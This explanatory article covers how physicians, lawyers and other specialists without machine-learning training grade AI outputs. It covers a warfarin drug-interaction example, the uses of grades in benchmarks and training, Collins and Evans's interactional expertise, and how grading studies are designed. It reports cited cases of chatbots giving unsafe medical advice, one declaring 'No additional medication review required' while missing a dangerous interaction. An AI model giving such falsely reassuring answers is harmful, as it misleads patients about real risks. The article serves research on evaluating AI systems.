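# How Domain Experts Without Technical Training Evaluate AI Outputs in Their Own Field

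## What are specialists asked to do when they grade an AI system?

In expert grading of AI outputs, people who work in a field, such as physicians, lawyers or financial advisers, judge what an AI system produces in that field. These specialists trained in their own profession and have never studied machine learning, the discipline that builds these systems. A specialist reads an answer to a patient, a draft contract or a clinical note and records a judgment of it. AI companies collect these judgments in bulk. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses for the company, an average of roughly 2,700 each.

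### One answer about warfarin

In an invented case, a woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, to lower her risk of a stroke. Her doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, for a urinary infection. She asks a chatbot whether she can take it with her other medicines. The chatbot says the antibiotic is fine and tells her to finish the course and drink plenty of water, but does not mention that the two drugs interact. Some weeks later, a physician working for the chatbot's developer has to grade the exchange.

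The antibiotic does interact with warfarin. It inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it probably also reduces the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. One study cited in the review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that older warfarin patients admitted to hospital with upper gastrointestinal bleeding had 3.84 times the usual odds of having received this antibiotic in the previous fortnight.

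AI systems do make mistakes of this kind. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), which proposes reviewing clinical AI failures one case at a time, describes a 72-year-old on warfarin with a urinary infection. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the same antibiotic and added, "No additional medication review required." *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a milder example, in which an AI wrongly stated that a patient's antibiotic had "no significant interaction" with the antidepressants under discussion.

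Four questions arise about the chatbot's answer, and it is easy to run them together.

*Detection* is noticing that an answer is bad. The warfarin answer contains a false statement (that the antibiotic is fine) and an omission (the interaction). Some scoring schemes separate the two. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) mark each required point as correct, missing or wrong, because a yes-or-no mark would give an omission and a false statement the same score. To notice an omission, a grader has to recall the missing point from memory, and everything else in the answer could be true. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that advises a parent on a child's fever without mentioning that a feverish infant under three months old needs emergency care.

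*Reliability* is the extent to which different experts give the same response the same grade, so it can't be measured from a single grade. In the study just mentioned, fifteen physicians divided up the questions so that exactly one of them graded each. This let the researchers cover the whole set, but they could not measure agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists graded the same 360 responses, and their grades agreed poorly.

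A verdict has *validity* if it is right, and graders can agree on a verdict that is wrong. Suppose the woman's antibiotic had been amoxicillin. Vega and colleagues report that some sources find no interaction between oral amoxicillin and warfarin, while a number of case reports describe slower clotting or bleeding when the two are taken together. Two physicians who learned from the same textbook might both pass the answer and both be wrong. Even perfect agreement can be weak evidence. In Mui and colleagues' study, two reviewers classified five cases on four dimensions and agreed all 20 times, but their initials are those of two of the paper's authors, who could be expected to read their own categories alike. Verdicts about warfarin can at least be checked against bleeding records. Jafari and colleagues point out that mental health has no equivalent, since whether a reply is good depends on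 the clinician's school of thought, the context, and effects that unfold over months.

Diagnosis means explaining why the system gave its answer by identifying which of several possible parts of the system produced the error. The term refers here to a fault in the AI system, not an illness in the patient. "It missed a drug interaction" is not a diagnosis, because it only restates the error in clinical language.

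### The parts that can fail

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that produces text a fragment at a time. *Training* sets the model's internal numbers, first using a very large body of text and then, usually, using examples and feedback that reward some kinds of answer over others. If the text included little on a subject, or the feedback rewarded reassuring answers, the model itself may be the source of a faulty answer. The model is the hardest part of the chatbot to inspect, because it has no line that corresponds to a particular subject, such as "warfarin".

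The model also receives *instructions* that developers place ahead of the user's question. This text, commonly called the system prompt, tells the model what role to play, how long to write and what to avoid. Users and graders generally never see it. Vague wording in it can cause specific mistakes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, a system that listens to consultations and updates the patient's chart. One clinician complained that it had recorded a patient's remarks about her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The development team traced the error to loose instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and also switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints fell, although it is hard to say how much each change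 contributed.

Many systems search a collection of *documents* and give the model passages to work from. OpenAI (2026) said at the January launch of ChatGPT for Healthcare that it draws on published medical research and a hospital's own policies and care pathways. The search can miss the right page or fetch an outdated one, and the model may then write a fluent answer from poor material. *Tools* are separate programs that the model can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a drug-interaction checker. A tool can return an error, the model can fail to use it, or the developer may never have connected it. For their warfarin case, Mui and colleagues recommend an automatic drug-interaction check that flags the drug pair whatever the model writes.

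Lastly, the answer a specialist grades depends partly on chance. A language model typically chooses each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. The physician grading the warfarin exchange sees only one answer and can't tell from the text whether the chatbot gives it every time or one time in twenty. Researchers who can afford it sample repeatedly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for *GDPval*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) drawn from the work of 44 occupations. They ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result.

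This is why "AI system" is a better name than "model" for what specialists grade. Patwardhan and colleagues changed only the instructions given to GPT-5, telling it, among other things, to check its files before submitting them. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to a human professional's rose by five percentage points.

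### Why specialists do the grading

Developers would rather not depend on people to grade AI systems. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam against a key, and it can test computer code by running it. Automatic testing of code partly explains why AI systems improved so quickly at programming, since they could try, fail and try again millions of times without a person checking the results. According to an article from The Verge and New York Magazine, reposted by beSpacific, few other activities give such clear feedback, and AI companies have collectively paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

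Most professional work has no answer key. Zhu and colleagues note that a reply to a medical question can be partly correct and incomplete, or can contain one unsafe claim among useful ones. The tasks in GDPval take an experienced professional seven hours on average, and the result is a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a legal memo. Two quite different versions of the same document may both be acceptable.

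Only part of the warfarin answer can be graded against a key. A lookup table would flag the drug pair, but a grader has to know the medicine and the patients to judge whether the reply should have told the woman to ring her doctor before the first tablet, and how to say so without scaring her into stopping her warfarin.

Specialists are expensive. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Grading also takes time, and a single comparison in GDPval took a grader more than an hour on average. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) says that expert clinical judgement is widely regarded as the gold standard, "but it does not scale." Developers therefore try to get as much use as they can out of each grade.

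### Where the grades go

Some grades become benchmark scores. In GDPval, professionals rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work done for the same task, one of them by a human expert. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or equals the human's. In the first results, from 2025, the best model scored 47.6%. By January 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 did better than the human baseline in every healthcare role the benchmark covers, a claim based on many individual professionals' judgments of which work was better. OpenAI included that result in its announcement of a product for hospitals.

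Physicians' benchmark grades are also reused to check automated graders, language models that grade outputs in place of a person. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used one to score 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. The grader applied criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. To check the grader, the researchers compared it with 6,200 grades that physicians had earlier given to other models' answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) likewise combines 9,217 scores from 11 physicians into a standard for automated graders. A physician's careless grades may therefore become part of the standard for systems that did not exist when the physician gave them.

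Other grades are used to train the model itself. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small-scale example from Vanguard, an investment company. The researchers wanted to train a model to rephrase users' questions so that a search would find the right documents. Experts scored about 100 rephrased questions 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the documents found answered the original question, and explained each score. The researchers turned these explanations into scoring instructions for a second language model, which graded the first model's attempts throughout training on about 79,000 questions. They combined its grades with an automatic measure of search success.

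They asked for degrees of quality because the training compares attempts at the same question. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of scores in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future. If scores are only pass or fail and the model succeeds one time in ten, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The scores are then identical, and the model learns nothing from that question. With finer scores, a near miss still scores higher than a hopeless try, so the model can learn even when all eight attempts fail.

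About 100 expert judgements steered a training run hundreds of times that size. The experiments used a public collection of general search questions, so they do not show how well the method works on financial documents. Bansal and colleagues checked their automated grader against expert scores before training with it. That check would reveal a grader that disagreed with the experts, but not a mistake the experts had made themselves. If physicians passed the warfarin answer in a scheme like this, training would make similar answers more common.

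Grades also inform decisions to put a system, or a new version of it, into use. For Hyperscribe, 20 clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, and changes to the system had to pass tests against such benchmarks before release. Over seven versions the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and the largest increase came when the developers adopted newer underlying models. OpenAI, as quoted by TechTarget, said that physician advisers tested 6,924 conversations before the release of ChatGPT for Clinicians and rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counts once, about 28 fell short. The percentage reflects physicians' verdicts, so the warfarin answer would have counted as safe and accurate if the physician grading it had missed the omission.

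### What "without technical training" means

"Without technical training" means that these specialists may not know how AI systems work, though they are highly qualified in their own fields. GDPval's professionals had 14 years of experience on average and had to get through an interview, a training session and a quiz before taking part. Some specialists also use AI in their jobs, and Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they used healthcare AI at work. A grader may have used a chatbot for years and have a good sense of where it tends to make mistakes, without knowing what a system prompt is or that the same prompt might produce a different answer next time.

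Specialists are limited by a lack of access as well as a lack of training. Mui and colleagues divide the record of a clinical AI failure into two parts. Clinicians fill in what they can see: the question, the answer, what a safe answer would have been, and the harm that could have followed. Investigators add the model version, the system prompt, the origin of the source data and the logs, if they can get them, since vendors control many of these tools and update them often. An engineer who saw only the warfarin answer could not identify its cause either, but would know which of those records to ask for.

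## What kind of expertise does a grader need?

A physician who grades the warfarin answer reads a text and records a verdict, but doesn't treat anyone. Does the job need a physician, or could someone who had spent ten years talking with physicians do it equally well? Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have studied the general question since the early 2000s. In their terms, a person has *contributory expertise* in a field if they can do its work, and *interactional expertise* if they can speak its language fluently. Practitioners normally have both. A few people, such as specialist journalists and coaches who never played the sport, have only interactional expertise.

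Collins based the idea on his own experience. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he recalls that he could talk physics with them over lunch and "do a pretty good job of it", although he could not do a calculation, help with the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

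### Language without practice

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call the underlying idea the *separation principle*. A community's understanding of its world grows out of both what its members do and how they talk, and there would be no language of tennis if nobody played it. But they argue that an individual can acquire that understanding from the talk alone. Their favourite example is Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth but, according to her neurologist Oliver Sacks, completely fluent.

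"Language" here means long conversation with insiders, including the assumptions they leave unsaid. Textbooks and lectures do not supply it. Conversation doesn't teach practical skills such as riding a bicycle, and Collins and Evans claim only that a fluent outsider can *judge* technical matters as well as a practitioner can. The boldest version of their claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, holds that in principle no test made up purely of language can distinguish a person with full interactional expertise from a practitioner. They offer it as a conjecture for others to attack and admit that it is very hard to test, because a person may fail from too little conversation or pass because they learned by watching or doing.

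An argument from 2000 shows the level of expertise they have in mind. Barry Barish, director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, told Collins that the planned 4-kilometre detectors would reach their target sensitivity. A 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the necessary level, and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more laser light inside the instrument. It had not, and the big detectors would need it, so Collins asked whether the new set-up could introduce noise that had not appeared in the prototype. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded such noise as a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

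Collins, an outsider, had asked a good question, but he did not think this entitled him to a say in the decision. His opinion would have no consequences, whereas Barish would act on his own judgement and answer for the result.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge sends written questions to two hidden players. One belongs to the judge's group and answers naturally, while the other pretends to belong. If judges cannot tell them apart, the pretenders have mastered the group's language.

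Colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, but people with normal colour vision seldom hear much about colour-blindness. Colour-blind players should therefore pass as colour perceivers, and colour perceivers should do badly when they pretend to be colour-blind. Perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, reverses the roles because people who have it are the minority, so they should find it easy to pass as people without it. The results matched both predictions. Collins, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), said that judges could not distinguish the colour-blind players from colour perceivers.

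Collins then played against a physicist, with both answering seven technical questions set by another physicist, a specialist in gravitational waves. Nine more physicists read the paired answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not decide which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

However, the rules helped Collins. They excluded mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers removed obvious signs of style from the dialogues. *Spot the physicist*, a review of Collins and Evans's book in Physics World, objected to the ban on mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist about it, who replied that mathematics was central to his work. Collins had shown that he could discuss the physics, but not that he could check it.

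In 2007 Collins and Evans tested a harder case, people who had been blind from a very early age. To tell who was sighted, a judge might ask how far over the line a tennis ball has to land before the umpire can be sure it is out. Collins and Evans expected their hypothesis to fail here, but blind participants passed as sighted much more successfully than sighted participants passed as blind.

A later experiment complicates this result. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read the 32 transcripts one at a time and marked each as genuine or pretended. The researchers measured performance by *d′*, which is z(H) − z(F). H is the share of genuine accounts a judge accepts as genuine, F is the share of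 pretended accounts the judge wrongly accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a *d′* of 0.

When judges tried to tell genuine accounts of crossing the street blind from pretended ones, blind judges scored 0.937, sighted mobility specialists 0.678, and sighted judges with little experience of blind people 0.441. For a judge with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to being right about 68%, 63% and 59% of the time. The specialists, who help blind people learn to get about, had 13 years' experience on average, but their lead over the other sighted judges was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). They are the closest parallel in the experiments to an engineer who has worked for years beside clinicians, and their long contact with blind people gave them a modest advantage at best. Even the blind judges' success may be partly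 due to a crude cue, length, since the genuine accounts averaged 338 words and the pretended ones 184.

Arsal and colleagues also expected blind pretenders to fool sighted judges completely, but the sighted judges scored 0.668, well above guessing, without being able to ask any questions. This counts against the strong hypothesis, though perhaps not heavily. The blind speakers were on average twenty years older than the sighted ones, so the judges may have been responding to differences unrelated to sight.

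### Recognising a good answer

Graders need to recognise a good answer, but they do not need to be able to pass as experts. A second game measured both abilities. Collins and eight other people answered eight new questions about gravitational waves, updated for 2015. Markers who did not know who had written each answer scored it from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), for a maximum total of 32. The table shows the average totals.

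| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

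The gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues and the social scientists scores that differed by ten points. The markers who knew the least about the field found all the answers about equally expert and gave both groups 19.

Training in a neighbouring field helped little. The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, yet they scored only two points more than the social scientists. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers. On average they gave the gravitational-wave physicists 22 and everyone else 18, and one of the two markers marked almost at random.

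These figures bear on the Physics World reviewer's argument that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist with interactional expertise. Collins separated the physicists from the social scientists by twelve points, while the two outside physicists separated them by four. But the comparison involves only three markers, one of whom was testing his own theory. Telling experts from non-experts is also easier than finding the mistake in an expert's paper, where the outside physicist's mathematics might matter a great deal.

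Collins also marked down correct answers, even though he could still talk fluently about the subject. One question asked why a future detector should go underground. He believed the main reason was to escape changes in air density caused by wind, and he marked the physicists down for answering differently. After many enquiries, he found that he was ten years out of date. The field had come to see tiny seismic ripples in the ground as the serious problem, and he had missed the change because he had stopped spending much time with the physicists.

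### Is talk enough?

The oldest objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that people become experts through bodily practice and that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. When the AI researcher Douglas Lenat offered Madeleine as a counterexample, Dreyfus and another philosopher, Evan Selinger, answered that she did have a body, with a front, a back and a sense of both. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, replied that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its speakers have, but an individual member can learn it without having such a body. The dispute matters more for computers than for human graders, who all have bodies. Dreyfus and Selinger's argument about Madeleine doesn't settle whether a grader needs practical experience in the field, such as having prescribed warfarin.

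Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, distinguishes between talking with practitioners, talking with them while also watching them work, and doing the work oneself. He and his co-author Lima argue that the type of immersion determines how much a person can understand, and they cite trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) accept that watching speeds up learning, but say that longer conversation might have achieved the same result. Their reply is logically fair, but it means that almost no evidence could count against their hypothesis. An employer choosing graders needs to know what people learn in the years they actually have.

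Ribeiro and Lima also criticise the imitation game for partly measuring the judge. Colour-blind judges know that other people imagine them reading traffic lights by the position of the lamp, so they can ask about this to catch a pretender. Judges with normal colour vision may not know which question would expose one. Collins and Evans agree that the judge matters, but reply that knowing what another group believes is a form of interactional expertise, and that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers. On either view, a chatbot may seem competent to a physician only because the physician did not ask a question that would have exposed its limits.

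Other critics want to loosen the concept. Plaisance and Kennedy would extend it to people who can interact "interestingly and productively" with practitioners, so that science can draw on more kinds of knowledge. *Interactional Expertise*, from the University of Waterloo's CoLab, also treats the concept as a way to legitimise relevant knowledge held by people whom others would not regard as experts. Collins and Evans object that a loose definition would admit parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for their child's autism. These parents had vivid experience and strong views, but no way of knowing which papers the specialists took seriously. In the warfarin case, a patient who has taken the drug for twenty years may know better than any doctor whether the advice is easy to follow. Collins and Evans would usually treat this knowledge as a different contributory expertise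 that does not extend to pharmacology.

Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), finds the distinction useful but criticizes "substantial inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness" in how Collins and Evans draw it. Collins and Evans concede part of this. They cannot decide, for instance, whether the manager of a technical project contributes to the field or only talks its language, and they do not think the question matters very much. It matters somewhat for grading, which is itself a kind of work. A physician who has reviewed thousands of chatbot answers has presumably become better at reviewing, but not necessarily a better physician.

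### What a clinician and an engineer can each judge

A clinician has contributory expertise in medicine but usually has neither contributory nor interactional expertise in machine learning. She can say that the warfarin answer is wrong, how much harm it might do and what the chatbot should have told the woman. She may have "beer-mat" knowledge of the system that produced it, Collins and Evans's name for the kind of facts that win pub quizzes, or the popular understanding that comes from good journalism. Even reading the research literature would not give her interactional expertise, because a reader who never talks with researchers has trouble telling which papers matter. She can therefore judge the answer very well and still be guessing when she explains what caused it.

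A machine learning engineer who has spent years in a hospital has contributory expertise in her own field and may well have interactional expertise in medicine. If the strong hypothesis is right, she could grade the warfarin answer as reliably as the clinician, and then investigate its cause.

The experiments support the weaker claim that a fluent outsider can tell good technical discussion from bad if the task needs no calculation and the outsider has had recent contact with the field. None of the games required the outsider to spot one dangerous omission in an otherwise sound answer, and none tested skills like reading a scan or examining a patient. An engineer with this background could reasonably flag answers that look wrong. Her approval of an answer deserves less trust, because she may never have heard doctors mention the exception it leaves out.

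Practitioners also have gaps in their knowledge. If astronomers cannot reliably answer questions about gravitational waves, "physician" may be too broad a description of a qualified grader. But Collins meant his questions to probe specialist knowledge, and most doctors should know about warfarin and common antibiotics. The choice of specialist matters more for narrower questions.

Somebody also has to choose the graders, often without knowing any medicine. Collins and Evans call the ability to judge other people's expertise *meta-expertise*. A set of reader's notes on their scheme, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, lists several kinds:

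- *Ubiquitous discrimination* is the everyday skill of sizing up a politician or a salesperson.
- *Local discrimination* relies on knowing the particular people involved.
- *Technical connoisseurship* is the judgement of someone like an architect, who can recommend tiles without ever having laid one.
- *Downward discrimination* is an expert's judgement of people who know less about the same field.
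- *Referred expertise* is experience from one field applied in another, as when a physicist runs a telescope project.

People with no knowledge of the field can also judge expertise by credentials, track record or experience. Collins and Evans think experience is the best of these, though it doesn't guarantee competence. An AI company that hires doctors with many years in practice relies on the same indicators.

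Once hired, the doctor mostly uses downward discrimination, which assumes that she knows more than whoever wrote the answer. That assumption fails if an AI system draws on a guideline that changed last month. She may then mark a correct answer wrong, as Collins did with the underground detector.

### Do language models have interactional expertise?

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that language models are not an example of interactional expertise, although they seem to be one because they can talk about medicine but cannot examine a patient. They say that models learn mainly from written text, while experts build and pass on much of their knowledge in speech, within small groups that outsiders cannot easily join.

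Their main evidence is how gravitational-wave physicists responded to a paper that Collins once sent them. A physics professor had written it, and one reader called it "professionally done", but the physicists recognised it as fringe science and declined to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were confined to a few like-minded people, and attacks on relativity had gone stale. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all these judgements as tacit, meaning that the physicists had absorbed them from colleagues without learning any explicit rule. Collins gives a similar example from 1996, when Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field whose reputation had collapsed, published a paper claiming new evidence for his old detections. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. But in 2015 the main physics preprint server's automatic screening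 program let the paper through.

Tacit knowledge can also concern equipment. Scientists who built an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams naturally stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, as that group did. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, but a builder could copy the arrangement without knowing why it mattered.

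Collins and Thorne also tested models directly in April 2025. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to the remaining box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding the car. Collins and Thorne's version takes place after an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching without considering that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers kept considered this possibility.

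The test is weaker than the striking contrast suggests. The researchers received 14 human replies and discarded four, two of them because they gave no reasons. Two of the remaining ten respondents put the odds at 50:50, a mistake the models avoided. The models are also long out of date. Collins and Thorne predicted that later models would solve the puzzle within a year or two because people would have written about it. A later success would therefore fit their theory as well as the rival view that models had become better at reasoning. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a supply of new puzzles.

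The larger argument is also open to doubt. If one person can acquire a field's understanding through language alone, it is not obvious why the language has to be spoken. Collins and Thorne accept that human trainers may pass some spoken knowledge on to a model, and that engineers might one day place a model inside an expert community to learn as Collins did. They think such a model would still lack a physicist's general apprenticeship, but they say that Collins, their standard example of an interactional expert, lacks it too.

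Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, Davies's definition is that a system knows a rule tacitly if a common internal cause explains its behaviour in all the cases the rule covers. This is a reply to people who think a model only stores separate facts, but it is not a full reply to Collins and Thorne, who think tacit knowledge belongs to a social group.

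*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses language models to put into words the tacit knowledge behind experts' replies to students' mistakes. In one of the two studies, human novices wrote their own replies under five conditions, and the researchers compared them with the experts' originals. If the finding in the title is right, much of what experts cannot articulate can be recovered from what they write. However, language models also scored the replies for usefulness and caring, so the study doesn't show whether experienced teachers would agree.

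The expertise a grader needs probably depends on how much of the field's knowledge is in print. Doctors have written about the interaction between warfarin and antibiotics for decades, so a lack of access to hospital conversations doesn't explain why a model would miss it. Collins and Thorne's argument is stronger where practice has moved ahead of the literature, or where the literature contains papers that insiders quietly ignore. *More problems of large language models* (2026), which sorts failures into 13 kinds, also identifies sources of information as the main cause.

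### Why fluent text is a poor sign of competence

A person's fluency in a technical language is fairly good evidence of competence. It takes years of conversation to acquire, and most people who spend years talking with surgeons are surgeons, nurses or others who work with them. People like Collins, who can discuss the physics but can't do it, are rare enough for listeners to ignore the possibility that a fluent speaker isn't competent.

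A language model breaks this connection. It learns from text to write in the manner of every well-documented profession, and it writes that way even when its answer is wrong. Readers without the relevant expertise have little else to judge by, and the social scientists who gave everyone between 17 and 20 points show how badly that can work. Expert-sounding prose can even make an error more persuasive, as *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) concludes about chatbots that researchers had deliberately misinformed about physics.

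The warfarin answer has the same advantage. Doctors often tell people with a urinary infection to finish the course and drink plenty of water, and a reader who did not know about the interaction would find the reply reassuring. A grader has to disregard how much the reply sounds like a doctor and ask what a doctor would have checked before giving it.

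## How is expert grading set up?

A physician can grade the chatbot's warfarin answer in at least three ways. She can mark it out of five, check it against a *rubric* (a written list of criteria), or say whether it is better than another answer (*pairwise comparison*). Whichever format she uses, her grades also depend on choices the organisers make before she starts reading.

### Choosing graders and hiding the source

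The organisers first decide who is qualified. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required graders to have at least four years in an occupation, ran background checks, and had them grade only work from their own occupation. Bologna, Pan and colleagues had a much smaller budget for *CQA-EVAL* (2025), which compared ways of grading answers to patients' questions. They hired six physicians through the freelance site Upwork at $25 an hour and concede that some of the credentials could be outdated or false. The questions were about primary care, but the physicians' specialties included pathology, radiology and surgery.

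Without careful setup, experts can end up grading work they don't understand, and their guesses look like any other grades. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let lawyers skip tasks outside their field. On a memo about employees' share awards in a merger, they skipped 19% of the evaluations they reached. Experts can also have a stake in the result. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), 14 clinicians in China wrote and checked the grading criteria. Those involved had to declare any ties to the models under test, and nobody with a direct conflict of interest could make the final decision on a disputed criterion.

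The next step is to hide where each output came from. Otherwise a grader's opinion of AI, or of a particular company, can affect the grade. GDPval removed labels and cleaned the file names, but the writing still contained clues. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because they did not want to alter the work. Asking graders afterwards to guess the source would have shown how well the blinding worked.

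### How much to grade at once

A single grade for the warfarin answer has to cover both the dangerous statement and the ordinary advice around it, so a developer who sees "3 out of 5" can't tell what went wrong. Grading smaller pieces might help, and Bologna and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from real patients, each answered by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded every answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by grading up to six randomly chosen sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer in view.

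The table shows how much the physicians agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence grades.

| What the physicians graded | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

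Splitting the answer into sentences improved physicians' agreement about correctness, because a physician can usually check a factual sentence by itself. It reduced agreement about relevance, which depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Agreement about risks was low either way. Bologna and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of noticing omissions, which don't appear in any sentence.

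Sentence grading took about 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for grading whole answers. Grading only three sentences took about as long as grading the whole answer, and the results still correlated strongly with those from grading six. This is a sensible way to compare systems over hundreds of answers, but a poor way to find a particular mistake, because if one sentence in six is false, a random three will miss it half the time.

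The choice of unit also changed which answers scored highest. When physicians graded whole answers for correctness, answers written by physicians scored 0.78 and the two models' answers scored 0.92 and 0.93. Graded sentence by sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99 and the models' scored 0.98 and 0.93. The physicians' answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders mistook length for correctness.

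In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits answers about contracts into separate assertions, called Legal Data Points. A lawyer can then tag each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and add any important point that is missing.

One of their examples is an answer about payment terms, with two correct points and one irrelevant one. It also leaves out that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. The formulas work as follows:

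- Correctness is correct points divided by correct plus incorrect points: 2/2 = 1.
- Precision is correct points divided by correct plus irrelevant points: 2/3.
- Recall is correct points divided by correct plus missing points: 2/3.
- Relevance combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is also 2/3.

On 150 questions about 12 contracts, the reviewers' agreement on correctness was 0.77 when they used a five-point scale and 0.88 when they graded each point in an answer separately. Agreement on relevance was almost the same with both methods, at 0.53 and 0.54. Lawyers can check an assertion against the contract, but they can't use it to determine how much the client needed to know. For distributor contracts, agreement on correctness still fell from 1 to 0.82, though that group had only 17 questions.

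The method depends on the model splitting each answer into sensible points, because a lawyer can give only one tag to a point that merges a true assertion with a false one. In an early test on a different set of answers, human experts found 2,144 separate points and the model found 1,964. Most of the researchers worked at Robin AI, a legal AI company, so they were testing their own method.

### Scales, anchors and practice

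A finer scale provides more information only if graders use the extra options in the same way. Bologna and colleagues began with five options, from "disagree" to "agree", and later merged them into three. They found that distinguishing "agree" from "partially agree" added variation but no information.

Graders also need *anchors*, written descriptions of what each grade means. Without them, two physicians who agree completely about the medicine might grade the warfarin answer differently, one giving it a 4 because most of its advice is sound and the other a 1 because it could cause a bleed. Bologna and colleagues wrote a codebook with definitions and real examples, which their graders could consult at any time. For *LexRubric*, a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had lawyers agree on standards for eight recurring situations before anyone wrote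 criteria for a particular question. One standard covers urgent legal procedures, and another what a response should do when the user has left out important facts.

Practice items show whether graders understand the anchors the same way. Bologna and colleagues ran two pilot studies and asked physicians to explain grades that differed widely from the others'. Organisers who skip this step discover misunderstandings only in the real data, if at all.

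Graders' standards can also change with practice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for this by having researchers rate a control idea again in a later round. If a researcher gave the control idea a 6 the first time and a 5 the second, the correction adds one point to that person's second-round ratings of AI-generated ideas. Without a control item, a system's scores could stay flat even though it had improved, because the graders had become stricter.

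### Several graders and their disputes

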